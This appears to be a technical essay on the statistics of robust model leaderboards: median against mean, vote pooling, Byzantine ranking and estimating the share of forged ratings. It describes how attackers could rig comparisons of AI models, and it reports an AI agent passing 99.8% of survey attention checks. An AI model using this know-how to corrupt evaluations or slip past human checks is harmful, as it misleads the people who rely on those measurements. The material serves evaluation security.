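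Effective gaps are not additive, because each comparison subtracts the biases of both models. Suppose models A, B and C have honest medians of 70, 67.5 and 65, each with a bias of 1.4. The effective gap between A and B is 2.5 − 2.8, or −0.3, so attackers can make B beat A. In a later round, they can make C beat B in the same way. C then wins despite being 5 points worse than A. A would have won a direct comparison with C, because their effective gap is 5 − 2.8, or 2.2, which is positive.

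Altschuler and colleagues therefore rule out adapting median elimination and two later algorithms with the same weakness. The best model has to stay in until every clearly worse one has been eliminated. A developer that compares each new version only with the current one and keeps the winner could build up the same loss. Each drop in quality may be small enough for attackers to hide, and after several steps the version in use could be much worse than one the developer dropped.

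### Median and mean on a 1-to-5 scale

On a 1-to-5 scale, corrupting a share ε of the ratings moves the mean by at most 4ε, which is 0.4 when ε is 10%. Suppose attackers forge a share ε of each model's ratings, giving model A ones and model B fives. A keeps the higher mean only if its lead in the mean of the honest ratings exceeds 4ε/(1 − ε), or about 0.44 when ε is 10%.

On wide scales, the bound on how far contamination can move the mean can be too weak to be useful. Altschuler and colleagues consider salaries between zero and a million dollars, where 10% contamination can move the mean by roughly $100,000. Most salaries lie much closer together than that, so the median moves far less. On a 0-to-100 scale with 10% forged ratings, choosing by mean requires a lead of 11.1 points, while choosing by median requires 2.8 points if the honest ratings are roughly normal with a standard deviation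 of 10.

Whole-number grades take away much of this advantage. Suppose 101 raters give a model 12 fives, 39 fours, 38 threes and 12 twos. The 51st value is a four, so the median is 4. If an attacker changes a single four to a one, corrupting less than 1% of the ratings, the median falls to 3, while the mean falls by only 0.03.

A median grade can also be very stable. If 80 of the 101 raters had given a 4 or a 5, the attacker would have needed to change 30 ratings to bring the median down to 3. This amounts to a yes-or-no vote on whether the model deserves at least a 4, so the limits for votes apply to the share who say yes. Readers can tell little about how robust a median of 4 is unless that share is published with it.

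The effect is strongest on a two-point scale. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators scored the reasonableness of each model-generated turn as either 1 or 5. If three annotators call a turn reasonable and two do not, changing one 5 to a 1 moves the median from 5 to 1, but the mean only from 3.4 to 2.6.

The formula for *U* covers whole-number ratings, but the guarantees for uniform sampling and successive elimination don't. Those guarantees assume that the share of ratings at or below *x* rises steadily as *x* increases near the median, whereas with whole-number ratings it rises only in jumps. Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* that this assumption excludes every discrete distribution. Published comparisons of models on short scales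 sometimes use means. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), for instance, converted four verbal ratings to numbers from 0 to 3 and compared models by mean and standard deviation. This is a reasonable choice on such a short scale, even when some of the ratings might be false.

### What the median costs when everyone is honest

The median usually needs more ratings than the mean for the same precision. With *n* honest ratings, the median's variance is about 1/(4*nf*²), where *f* is the density of the ratings at the median. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, this is πσ²/(2*n*), compared with σ²/*n* for the mean, so the median needs π/2 (about 1.57) times as many ratings. For each model, the median of 1,000 ratings is then about as precise as the mean of 637.

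Real ratings are seldom normally distributed, and the accuracy lost by using the median instead of the mean varies. *AGORA* (2026) combined the scores of five AI judges, language models that grade texts, and tested the results on three data sets with human ratings. On the full data, the median did slightly better than the mean for news summaries (0.548 against 0.543) but worse for dialogue responses (0.669 against 0.703) and translations (0.427 against 0.434). All the judges were AI models and none were attackers, so these figures are weak evidence of how much accuracy the median would lose with human raters.

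A trimmed mean is a compromise that drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings and averages the rest. Mukherjee and colleagues used it with successive elimination and with a second algorithm that concentrates on the two candidates hardest to tell apart. They wanted the model with the highest mean, which may not have the highest median. Their analysis covers only oblivious attackers, and they trim a share of ε/2 from each end, which is too little if the attack is one-sided. If 10% of ratings are false and all of them are extremely high, trimming the top 5% leaves half of the false ones in. Trimming has to remove at least ε from each end, plus a margin for random variation.

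In their simulation with four normally distributed arms and ε = 10%, successive elimination needed slightly fewer samples with medians than with trimmed means. In a test on users' ratings of how funny *New Yorker* cartoons were, their second algorithm needed the fewest samples. They attribute this to its tighter confidence intervals, so the result is not evidence that trimmed means work better than medians.

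*Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to A/B-testing and best-arm identification* (2019) provides confidence limits for medians that stay valid at every sample size, whatever the shape of the distribution, so an analyst can check the medians as ratings come in. The limits require independent ratings from one unchanging source, so the analyst has to add the bias from corruption separately.

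### Median-grade voting

Voting theorists have also proposed choosing by median. In *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*, Balinski and Laraki (2007) proposed majority judgment, in which each voter gives every candidate a grade such as "Excellent" or "Good" and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. If the number of voters is even, the lower of the two middle grades counts. *Level-strategyproof Belief Aggregation Mechanisms* (2021) describes this median grade as the highest that an absolute majority approves. Paris adopted a version with four grades for its participatory budget in 2020, according to *Grading and Ranking Large number of candidates* (2023). That version first converts each project's grades to percentages, because some projects receive more grades than others.

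Balinski and Laraki were concerned with judges who exaggerate. If a judge gives a grade above the median, raising it further changes nothing, and lowering it can only bring the median down. A judge who wants the final grade to be as close as possible to their own opinion therefore has no reason to lie. Among continuous grading rules that treat all judges alike and meet a few other basic conditions, only those that pick the grade at a fixed place in the sorted list have this property. Balinski and Laraki also counted the judges who can raise a final grade and those who can lower it, counting twice any judge who can do both. In the worst case the total is 2*n* for the mean of *n* grades and *n* + 1 for the median, or 10 and 6 with five judges.

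The protection is weaker when the judges care about the ranking. Balinski and Laraki proved that no grading rule of this kind can stop a judge from improving a favourite's position by lying. With medians, a judge who prefers A but sees B ahead can raise A's final grade or lower B's, but not both. To do both, the judge must have graded A below its median and B above its median. Since B's median is higher, the judge would then have graded B above A, which contradicts the preference for A. This limits what one person can do, but attackers with many accounts can use some to raise their favourite and others to lower its rival.

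Coarse grades also produce ties, and a tie-break can be much more fragile than a median. At a wine competition in the Bordeaux region in 2006, juries of up to five people graded 1,247 wines on a five-grade scale, and 97% of the grades fell in three of the five. Majority judgment breaks a tie by removing one median grade from each tied candidate and comparing the new medians, repeating this until they differ. For example, grades of 7, 7, 9, 10 and 11 give successive medians of 9, 7, 10, 7 and 11.

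*Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022) describes another rule, typical judgment, which takes the median, adds the share of grades above it and subtracts the share below it. Suppose two models have a median of 4. A has 30% of its grades above the median and 25% below, so it scores 4.05. B has 28% above and 26% below, so it scores 4.02. Changing 2% of A's grades from five to one leaves its median at 4 but lowers its score to 4.01, and B wins. So when the medians tie, false ratings only have to overcome the narrow lead in the tie-break.

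Honest raters can make the model they prefer lose by submitting their ratings. According to Electowiki's *Majority Judgment*, this can happen only if, among other conditions, they grade both models on the same side of the winning median. Suppose A's grades are 1, 3 and 3, and B's are 1, 2 and 4, so A's median is 3 and B's is 2. Two more raters then each give A a 5 and B a 4. A's median stays at 3, but B's rises to 4, so B wins because two people who preferred A took part. Attackers who want B to win could submit the same ratings on purpose, and a check for accounts that always rate B above A would miss them.

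## Counting raters instead of votes

Suppose 950 honest people each cast five votes on a leaderboard, and one hostile person opens 50 accounts and casts 100 votes from each. The leaderboard then has 4,750 honest votes and 5,000 false ones. The corrupted share is 51% of the votes, 5% of the accounts and about 0.1% of the people.

A limit such as one half applies to whatever unit the procedure counts. If the site adds up votes, whoever votes most often has the most influence, and this attacker has a majority. If it gives each account one verdict, the attacker has 5% of the verdicts but could gain more by opening more accounts. Giving each person one verdict would avoid both problems, and the attack would hardly matter, but the site would have to find out who is behind each account.

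### What pooling gains

Counting raters can also raise the limit itself. Suppose every honest rater compares models A and B on *m* prompts, where *m* is odd, and each vote independently favours A with the same probability *p*. The site takes whichever model gets more of a rater's votes as that rater's verdict. The probability *P* that an honest verdict favours A is the sum, over every *j* above *m*/2, of

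C(*m*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*m* − *j*),

where C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* votes out of *m*. Attackers who add forged raters with the verdict B face the same arithmetic as attackers who forge votes, with *P* in place of *p*. The limit is therefore 1 − 1/(2*P*).

| Votes per rater | Limit at *p* = 0.503 | Limit at *p* = 0.55 | Limit at *p* = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 9% | 16.7% |
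| 5 | 1.1% | 16% | 27% |
| 25 | 2.4% | 28% | 41% |
| 101 | 4.6% | 41% | 49% |

If each honest rater casts 25 votes, and each vote favors A with probability *p* = 0.60, about 85% of honest raters reach the verdict A. Pooling each rater's votes into one verdict cancels most honest votes for B, because the same rater usually cast more votes for A. The attackers therefore have to supply nearly all of B's support.

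The median is useful again here because each rater now supplies a number, the share of their votes that favour A. The median of these shares is above 50% exactly when most raters favour A. Suppose 20% of raters are forged and always vote for B. With 25 votes per rater, A gets 48% of all votes, so B wins by the mean. But about 68% of raters still favour A, so A wins by the median.

Pooling does little when two models are nearly tied. At *p* = 0.503, which corresponds to the gap between Arena's top two text models in September 2026, each rater would have to cast about 29,000 votes on the pair to raise the limit to 41%.

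### Disagreement that does not average out

The table assumes that honest raters differ only by chance. Suppose instead that 60% of honest raters always prefer A and 40% always prefer B, perhaps because one group likes detailed answers and the other likes short ones. Since each rater always votes the same way, an honest rater's verdict favours A with probability 0.60, just as a single honest vote does. The limit therefore stays at 16.7% however many votes each rater casts.

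In general, as the number of votes per rater grows, the limit approaches 1 − 1/(2*q*), where *q* is the share of honest raters who lean towards A. It approaches one half only if all of them do. Zhang and Chen (2025) make this condition explicit in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*. Their method looks for the ranking that agrees with the most rater comparisons, and it lets raters differ greatly in how strongly they prefer one item to another. Their proof that the ranking converges to the right one assumes that every rater is more likely to put the better item first, an assumption that a lasting 60/40 split breaks.

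Pooling votes can change the winner even when nobody is lying. Suppose 45% of raters favour A in 90% of their votes, and the other 55% favour A in 40% of theirs. A wins 62.5% of the votes, but 55% of the raters prefer B. Before choosing whether to count votes or raters, a developer has to decide whether "better" means winning more comparisons or being preferred by more people.

A published total of 6,000 votes for model A and 4,000 for model B could come from raters who all lean slightly towards A, or from two camps that each always vote for the same model. An analyst can tell these apart only with records that link each vote to a rater and include several votes from each rater.

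### Learning from untrusted batches

A verdict records only whether a rater's share is above 50%. Research on untrusted batches examines how accurately any method can estimate the win probability from the full counts. *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (Qiao and Valiant, 2017) introduced the problem. Its motivating example was phone keyboards, which learn corrections from millions of users, a few of whom may want to sabotage them. Each source supplies a batch of at least *m* samples. A fraction ε of the sources can supply any data they like, and can choose it after seeing the honest batches.

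Qiao and Valiant proved that the best achievable error is proportional to

η + ε/√*m*,

where η is the most by which an honest source's own distribution may differ from the one the analyst wants. More sources cannot reduce this error. Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, restate the lower bound with explicit constants. For a vote between two models, it means that no method can guarantee an error in *p* below

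*d* + ε/(2√(2*m*)),

where *d* is the most by which an honest rater's own win probability may differ from *p*. With 10% hostile raters and *d* = 0, this comes to 3.5 percentage points at one vote each, 0.7 at 25 votes and 0.35 at 100.

The square root comes from the scatter in honest raters' shares, which typically lie within about 1/√*m* of *p*. A hostile rater who reports a share much further away stands out. If a fraction ε of raters are hostile and each report a share about 1/√*m* away from *p*, they shift the average by only about ε/√*m*. When each rater casts only one vote, every vote is either for A or for B, so there is no normal range that would expose or limit a hostile rater. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019), in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, note that an error of order ε is then unavoidable.

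Collecting more votes per rater does not shrink *d*. If honest raters' win probabilities can be five percentage points from the target, the estimate can be too. In the lasting 60/40 split, some honest raters have a win probability of 0, which is 0.6 from the target, so *d* is 0.6 and the bound allows almost any estimate.

Qiao and Valiant's first method has a guarantee only for ε below 1/900, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of possible answers, though a vote between two models has only two. Jain and Orlitsky devised a fast method for any hostile share below one half. For a two-way vote it works roughly as follows:

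1. Compute each rater's share of votes for A, and take the median of the shares as a provisional estimate.
2. Give each rater a score of zero if their share is close to the median, and otherwise the squared distance from it.
3. If the total score is higher than honest raters would plausibly produce, delete raters at random, with probability proportional to their scores, until it is low enough. Each deletion removes a hostile rater with probability at least 95%.
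4. Average the votes of the remaining raters.

The method uses the median to locate honest raters, then averages all of their votes. But the constants in the proof are very large. With 10% hostile raters and 100 votes each, "close to the median" means within 68 percentage points, so with a median of 60% the filter could never remove anyone. The theorem guarantees an error in *p* of at most five points only when each rater supplies about 23,000 votes. In simulations, the method did almost as well as one that knew which batches were hostile, even when 49% of them were. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the attacks that the simulations' designers thought of.

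At one half, as Qiao and Valiant point out, the mirror argument makes estimation impossible.

### Byzantine Spectral Ranking

These methods need many votes from each rater on the same question. A leaderboard of 100 models has 4,950 pairs, so a visitor who casts 25 votes will seldom see the same pair twice. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) instead pools a voter's judgments of one model against several opponents.

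"Byzantine" is a computing term for participants who may behave in any way. Here the hostile voters know the models' true scores, the ranking algorithm, every honest vote and which pairs the site compares, and they can coordinate. Honest voters all follow the same Bradley–Terry model. A voter gives the same answer each time they see a pair, so asking again adds no information. The site must assign pairs to voters before any votes come in.

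Datar and colleagues start from Rank Centrality, a ranking method by Negahban, Oh and Shah. In this method, a walker moves from model to model and is more likely to step to a model that often beats the current one. Each model's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run, so better models score higher. With honest votes and enough comparisons, these scores converge to the true ones.

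Datar and colleagues proved that if a constant fraction of voters are hostile and always choose the worse model, there are true scores for which the error never falls to zero, however many models and votes there are. The hostile voters don't need to know how the honest ones voted. The theorem's lower bound on the error is tiny, below half a percent whatever the scores, but in their simulation with 200 items, Rank Centrality's order had almost no correlation with the true one when about 30% of voters used this strategy.

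Byzantine Spectral Ranking removes suspicious voters before it runs Rank Centrality. For each model, it goes through these steps:

1. Pick a panel of voters at random, and have each of them compare the model with all *d* of its assigned opponents.
2. Divide the opponents into a plus group and a minus group. For each voter, add the votes on the plus group and subtract those on the minus group.
3. Take the median of these totals across the panel.
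4. Mark every voter whose total is far from the median.
5. If more voters are marked than chance among honest voters would explain, remove all the marked voters.
6. Do this for all 2^*d* ways of dividing the opponents.

Step 3 works because fewer than half of the voters are hostile. Nearly every honest total is close to its expected value, so more than half of all totals are, and the median must lie among them. Step 6 uses many divisions to catch coordinated attacks. A group of attackers may favour a model against some opponents and oppose it against others so that their overall total looks normal, but one of the divisions matches this pattern and reveals it. The filter leaves hostile voters in if they are too few or too moderate to change the ranking, because removing them would also discard their useful votes.

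If the hostile share stays below one half by a fixed amount, the error shrinks towards zero as the number of models and the number of votes per pair grow. Datar and colleagues proved that if the share is one half or more, no algorithm can succeed for all true scores with probability above one half. Their proof, like the mirror argument, swaps the roles of two equal groups.

So this method can tolerate corruption up to one half even though honest votes are split, whereas a vote count with *p* = 0.60 fails at 16.7%. The difference comes from assuming that all honest voters share the same scores, so their disagreement is pure chance and averages out over many opponents. If honest voters formed groups with opposite tastes, the totals in step 2 would form separate clusters, and the filter could remove the smaller group as if its members were attackers.

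The first version of the algorithm is slow because the number of divisions doubles with each opponent, from 1,024 for ten opponents to about a billion for 30. A faster version splits the opponents into buckets of about log₂ *n* each, where *n* is the number of models, and checks each bucket separately. Its running time grows at most in proportion to *n*².

The guarantee is a long way from practical use. For a hostile share of 40%, the first version needs at least 450 votes per pair for each opponent that a model faces, or 4,500 votes per pair with ten opponents. By the paper's own calculation, the fast version with the thresholds from the proof would start to remove voters only above about 10²¹ models, so the experiments used much lower thresholds. With these, its error was about half of Rank Centrality's under the most damaging attack, in which the hostile voters all follow one arbitrary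 fixed order. On real rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people, with simulated attackers, the original version had the smaller error in most cases, but the order of the sushi improved only slightly. The proof does not cover the lower thresholds, so the evidence for the version that uses them is limited to the attacks tested.

### Attackers who only reverse the honest odds

One half is much easier to reach against weaker attackers. Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, wanted to find the *K* best items when a share *h* of votes is honest and the rest reverse the honest odds. If an honest vote favours A with probability *p*, a hostile one favours A with probability 1 − *p*. The recorded share for A is then

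*hp* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*) = 1/2 + (2*h* − 1)δ,

which is above one half whenever *h* is. With *p* = 0.60 and 40% hostile votes, A still gets 52%. If the same attackers always voted for B, A would get 36%. The restraint of these attackers, who cast 40% of their votes for A, is what allows a simple vote count to survive here.

Suh and colleagues proved that when *h* is known, the number of votes needed is proportional to 1/(2*h* − 1)². That is 25 times as many votes when 40% are hostile as when none are, and 100 times as many when 45% are. If the analyst has to estimate *h* from the same votes, their method's guarantee requires a number proportional to 1/(2*h* − 1)⁴, or 625 times as many at 40%. They left open whether a better method could avoid the extra votes.

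### Finding honest raters from their agreement

A different approach estimates how reliable each rater is. In *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries*, Kleindessner and Awasthi (2018) study workers who answer yes-or-no questions with a right answer, and assume that at least *n*/2 + 2 of the *n* workers are honest. Each honest worker has a fixed error rate below one half and makes mistakes independently of everyone else. The other workers can do anything, including colluding perfectly.

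The method uses how often two workers agree. If their error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, they agree with probability

1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁*e*₂ + 2*c*,

where *c* is the covariance between their chances of error from question to question. It is zero if either worker is honest. Three honest workers therefore give three equations in three unknown error rates. If they agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, for example, the only solution with error rates below one half is 10%, 20% and 30%. No answer key is needed.

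The analyst doesn't know which three workers to trust, so the algorithm tries many triples. It looks for a solution in which at least *n*/2 + 2 workers have zero covariance with everyone. Only one such solution can exist, because any two groups of that size share at least four workers, and three are enough to determine all the error rates. If only half of the workers are honest, the honest group and the hostile group can each look like the reliable one. After finding the error rates, the algorithm takes a vote that gives more weight to more reliable workers.

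The guarantee requires most workers to answer most of the questions. *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) relaxes this requirement. Its algorithm repeatedly estimates each worker's skill from agreement with the others, ignoring the most extreme values in every round. The number of hostile workers it tolerates depends on which workers share questions, so a few well-placed attackers can do more harm than the same number elsewhere.

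Some results go beyond one half by assuming limits on what attackers can do. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) allows adversaries to depend on one another but not to see honest answers. Its method can in principle tolerate all but *K*² of the annotators being hostile, where *K* is the number of possible labels. With 100 annotators and two labels, it could tolerate 96 hostile annotators. The mirror argument still holds, so the method needs further assumptions to separate honest annotators from hostile ones.

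These models of rater error fit preferences less well than they fit questions with right answers. Raters who like long answers will favor the same AI model on the same prompts, so their "errors" are correlated even without collusion. Kleindessner and Awasthi's method would count these raters as adversaries, and its guarantee would no longer hold if too many raters shared tastes.

### Many accounts, one source

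Datar and colleagues, Kleindessner and Awasthi, and the work on untrusted batches all allow hostile raters to collude without limit. Their guarantees hold whether 200 false accounts belong to 200 people or to one, as long as ε includes every account the attackers control.

An estimate of ε is much less reliable when a few people control many hostile accounts. Suppose a site has 900 honest raters and expects about 100 hostile accounts, or 10% of the total. If each hostile account belongs to a different person acting independently, the corrupted share will almost certainly stay below 16.7%, the level at which a vote with *p* = 0.60 fails. Now suppose each hostile person runs 100 accounts, and such people turn up at random, with an average of one per contest. There is a 26% chance that two or more will appear, which raises the corrupted share to at least 18%. The average number of hostile accounts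 is the same in both cases, but in the second, about a quarter of contests can go to the wrong model. An analyst who estimates ε from past contests therefore needs to know the largest plausible number of accounts per person as well as the average corrupted share.

All of these guarantees assume that honest raters vote independently, but several may consult the same AI system before they vote. If that system always prefers B and 10% of honest raters always follow its advice, a contest with *p* = 0.60 among the other honest raters becomes one with *p* = 0.54, and the limit for forged votes falls from 16.7% to 7.4%. If 30% follow it, A's share of honest votes falls to 42% and B wins without any attacker.

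### What correlated votes are worth

Statisticians measure this loss of independence with the effective sample size, the number of independent votes that would give an equally precise average. If *n* votes have an average pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their mean is 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent votes. The effective sample size is therefore

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

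With 100 votes and a correlation of 0.1, *n*<sub>eff</sub> is 100/10.9, or about 9. More votes hardly help, because *n*<sub>eff</sub> can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

Correlations too small to notice can greatly reduce the information in a large number of votes. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) calculates that detecting a margin of five percentage points with 90% probability takes 1,051 independent votes. A correlation of 0.0001 among all votes raises this to 1,174. At 0.001, no number of votes is enough, since even infinitely many would be equivalent to only 1,000 independent votes. At that correlation, the 27,189 votes for Arena's top text model in September 2026 would be equivalent to about 965 independent votes.

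Lee also looked for such correlation in Arena's data and found almost none. But the test covered only votes on the same prompt, and visitors to Arena rarely reuse a prompt. It would miss the correlation that shared tastes, multiple accounts or a common AI adviser would produce between votes on different prompts.

The evidence is much stronger for AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine of them, from seven model families, 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth

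9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges.

The panel was right on 72.0% of questions, barely better than its best member at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Using judges from different developers did not make their errors independent, since each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different families. People were not fully independent either, because some questions mislead many of them at once. By the same formula, ten human labels per question were worth 5.8 independent ones.

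Other panels give similar results. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports average correlations between 0.49 and 0.71 among 13 AI judges. The panel is therefore equivalent to at most about 2.0 independent judges at the lowest correlation and 1.4 at the highest. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a panel of ten was equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. In one sample of 100 pairs, a test that treated all 1,000 votes as independent gave a *z* score of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Counting each pair once gave 1.52, which is not significant.

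Asking the same model repeatedly adds even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates that ten ratings from one model are equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on an answer-checking test. So ten raters who all copy their verdicts from the same assistant probably supply little more information than one rater, even if all ten are real people with separate accounts.

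### When the honest majority is wrong

The effective sample size describes how much a result varies, not whether it is centred on the right answer. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published the classical argument for large juries, which is that a larger jury is more reliable if each juror is independent and more likely right than wrong. The same mathematics makes a larger jury more likely to be wrong if a shared error makes each juror more likely wrong than right on a question.

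Kohli's panel was unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and on 29 of these (9.1%) all nine judges gave the same wrong answer, even though no one was attacking the panel. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Some of these questions are ambiguous, and the majority of 100 people may not be right about all of them. The median can't correct an error that all nine judges share, because the middle value is also wrong.

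People comparing chatbots can share errors too. If most raters cannot check a technical answer and prefer the more confident one, honest votes may favour the worse model. In that case *p*, as defined for votes, is below one half, and the tolerance for corruption is zero because the worse model is likely to win even without an attack. Pooling each rater's votes makes this worse, because it turns a slight lean towards the wrong model into a more consistent preference for it.

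More complex ways of combining the votes cannot fix this. Kohli tried weighting the judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers, and also tried a standard method that estimates each judge's errors from the votes alone. At best, these methods closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel and independent judges. When raters share an error, the votes look just as they would if the majority were right, so detecting the error requires evidence from outside the votes.

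## Estimating the corrupted share and using trusted judgments

The guarantees described so far require the analyst to set an upper limit on ε. If the limit is too low, the analyst may announce the wrong winner, and if it is too high, the analyst may be unable to announce any.

Suppose a site records 54% of the votes for model A. If attackers forged at most a fraction ε of all votes, A's share of the honest votes lies between

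(*s* − ε)/(1 − ε) and *s*/(1 − ε),

where *s* is the recorded share. The lower end applies if every forgery favoured A, and the upper end if every forgery favoured B. The lower end is above one half only when ε is below 2*s* − 1, which is 8% here. With a limit of 5%, the range is 51.6% to 56.8%, so the analyst picks A. If the attackers really forged 10%, that range is too narrow and honest voters may prefer B. With a limit of 20%, the range is 42.5% to 67.5%. The analyst then can't name a winner however many votes come in, even if all of them are honest.

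Methods that discard suspicious data have the same difficulty. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) studies experts who each report "high" or "low" on a yes-or-no question, while adversaries see the honest reports and know the answer. If the adversaries' share γ is small enough and the loss is the absolute error, the best rule drops the *k* lowest and *k* highest reports and averages the rest, where *k* is the number of adversaries. Setting *k* too low can leave false reports in, and setting it too high discards honest ones. Even with the right *k*, the bound on the extra loss is proportional to γ/(1 − 2γ), and adding more experts does not reduce it.

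### Why the totals do not reveal the share

Three very different contests can produce the same 10,000 votes:

| What happened | Honest votes, A to B | Forged votes | Recorded votes, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A close contest with no attack | 5,400 to 4,600 | none | 5,400 to 4,600 |
| A clear win for A, with attackers helping B | 5,400 to 3,600 | 1,000 for B | 5,400 to 4,600 |
| A narrow win for B, with attackers helping A | 4,400 to 4,600 | 1,000 for A | 5,400 to 4,600 |

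Honest voters prefer A by 60% to 40% in the second row, but prefer B in the third. A million more votes in the same proportions would fit all three rows equally well.

Cho, Luo and Gao (2025) give an even simpler case in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*. If 10% of a long list of yes-or-no answers are "yes", the honest rate may be 10% with no corruption, or zero with 10% of the answers false. An analyst who does not know which is true must report an interval at least ten percentage points wide, whatever the sample size. The interval can be narrower when the answers are nearly unanimous. If every answer is "no" and fewer than half are false, the honest rate must be close to zero, because false answers cannot remove honest ones.

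Collecting several votes from each rater can narrow the interval. If all honest raters have the same win probability, their individual totals follow a known bell-shaped curve. Attackers can add raters to make the curve look centred elsewhere, but they cannot remove the honest raters in its far tail. With *m* votes per rater, Cho and colleagues found that the best possible interval shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*m* when *m* is large. This does not work if honest raters have lasting differences in taste, because their totals then don't follow a single known curve.

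### What an unknown share costs

The median can be calculated without knowing ε. The difficulty is in saying how far to trust it. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, worked out the cost for normally distributed ratings under Huber contamination. When ε is known, the shortest reliable interval for the honest median has a length of order

1/√*n* + ε

in standard deviations, where *n* is the number of ratings. When the analyst knows only that ε is at most 5%, the length is of order

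1/√(log *n*) + 1/√(log(1/ε)).

An analyst who suspects corruption needs far more ratings to narrow the interval, even if all of them are honest. Starting from 1,000 ratings, an analyst who knows the data are clean can halve the interval's width by collecting 4,000 in total. One who suspects corruption needs about a trillion, because the logarithm of the number of ratings has to quadruple.

Luo and Gao's interval uses the extreme ratings. If the honest median were much lower than it seems, there would be more very low ratings than the site recorded, since attackers can add ratings but not remove honest ones. The low tail therefore gives a lower limit for the median, and the high tail likewise gives an upper limit. Ratings further from the centre give tighter limits, but *n* normal ratings extend only √(log *n*) standard deviations from it, up to a constant factor, which is why the interval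 shrinks so slowly.

Later work found similar limits in related problems. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, considered weaker attackers, who can shift the mean of an observation but not the random noise around it. If the size of the noise is also unknown, no valid interval can shrink faster than *n*^(−1/8), a rate at which halving the interval takes 256 times as many observations. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extended Luo and Gao's result to *d* scores at once, such as separate ratings for accuracy and tone. They also found a computational barrier for a broad class of algorithms. To reduce the uncertainty to about 1/√*m*, these algorithms need a number of ratings that grows like *d* raised to a power proportional to *m*.

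### Control questions and repeated pairs

Since the totals do not reveal ε, analysts look for other evidence about the raters. The usual method is to mix in control questions, which have known answers. For models, a control question could pair a good answer with an obviously broken one. If honest raters pass with probability *h* and false raters with probability *g*, the expected pass rate is

*c* = (1 − ε)*h* + ε*g*, which gives ε = (*h* − *c*)/(*h* − *g*).

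For example, suppose honest raters pass 95% of the time, false raters pass 50% of the time by guessing, and the recorded pass rate is 90%. The estimate of ε is then 11%.

This assumes that the analyst knows *h* and *g*, and that false raters do worse on the controls. The method works for people who click at random, but attackers who want B to win can pass the controls as often as honest raters and lie only when they recognise B's answers. The recorded rate then stays at 95% whatever ε is, and the formula gives an estimate of zero. Burke and Klein (2021), in *Confident in the Crowd*, also point out that a test at the start misses later changes in a rater's reliability. They propose scoring raters continuously by their agreement with the consensus, but this is useful only while the consensus is right.

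Automated respondents pass such checks easily. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys on its own. According to CloudResearch, a company that recruits survey participants, the agent passed 99.8% of attention checks in 6,000 trials. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026) explains that researchers designed these checks for inattentive or confused people, not for adversaries who adapt.

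Another check is to show a rater the same pair twice, perhaps with the answers in swapped positions, on the assumption that honest raters repeat their verdicts and careless ones do not. An attacker who always picks B would pass, and so could an agent like Westwood's, which remembered its earlier answers. Honest raters may also look careless when the models are close. If each vote independently favours A with probability 0.60, an honest rater gives the same verdict twice only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for someone tossing a coin.

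### Agreement between raters and unusual behaviour

Agreement between raters can also help identify dishonest ones, provided that honest raters make independent errors. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* uses this agreement to divide raters into two groups, but the analyst must already trust one rater, or assume that most are honest, to know which group to believe. The method then merges the suspected adversaries' answers into a single extra voter instead of discarding them, which limits the damage if the division is wrong.

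A careful attacker can vote honestly on most pairs and lie only on the few that matter. If many rater accounts ran on one AI system, they would agree with each other more than people do, and a method that treats agreement as a sign of skill could mistake them for the best raters.

Analysts can also test whether the data depart from a model of normal behaviour, such as typical response times. The test is only as reliable as its model of how honest people behave. In 2026, Van der Stigchel and colleagues used response times and correlations between successive trials to suggest that bots might have entered one of their studies. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026), they accepted another researcher's demonstration that these signs were not enough to establish that bots had done so.

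If the model of honest behaviour is right, a departure from it gives a lower bound on the corrupted share, ε. But the guarantees need an upper bound, and finding no departure does not give one, because attackers may be imitating a different honest population.

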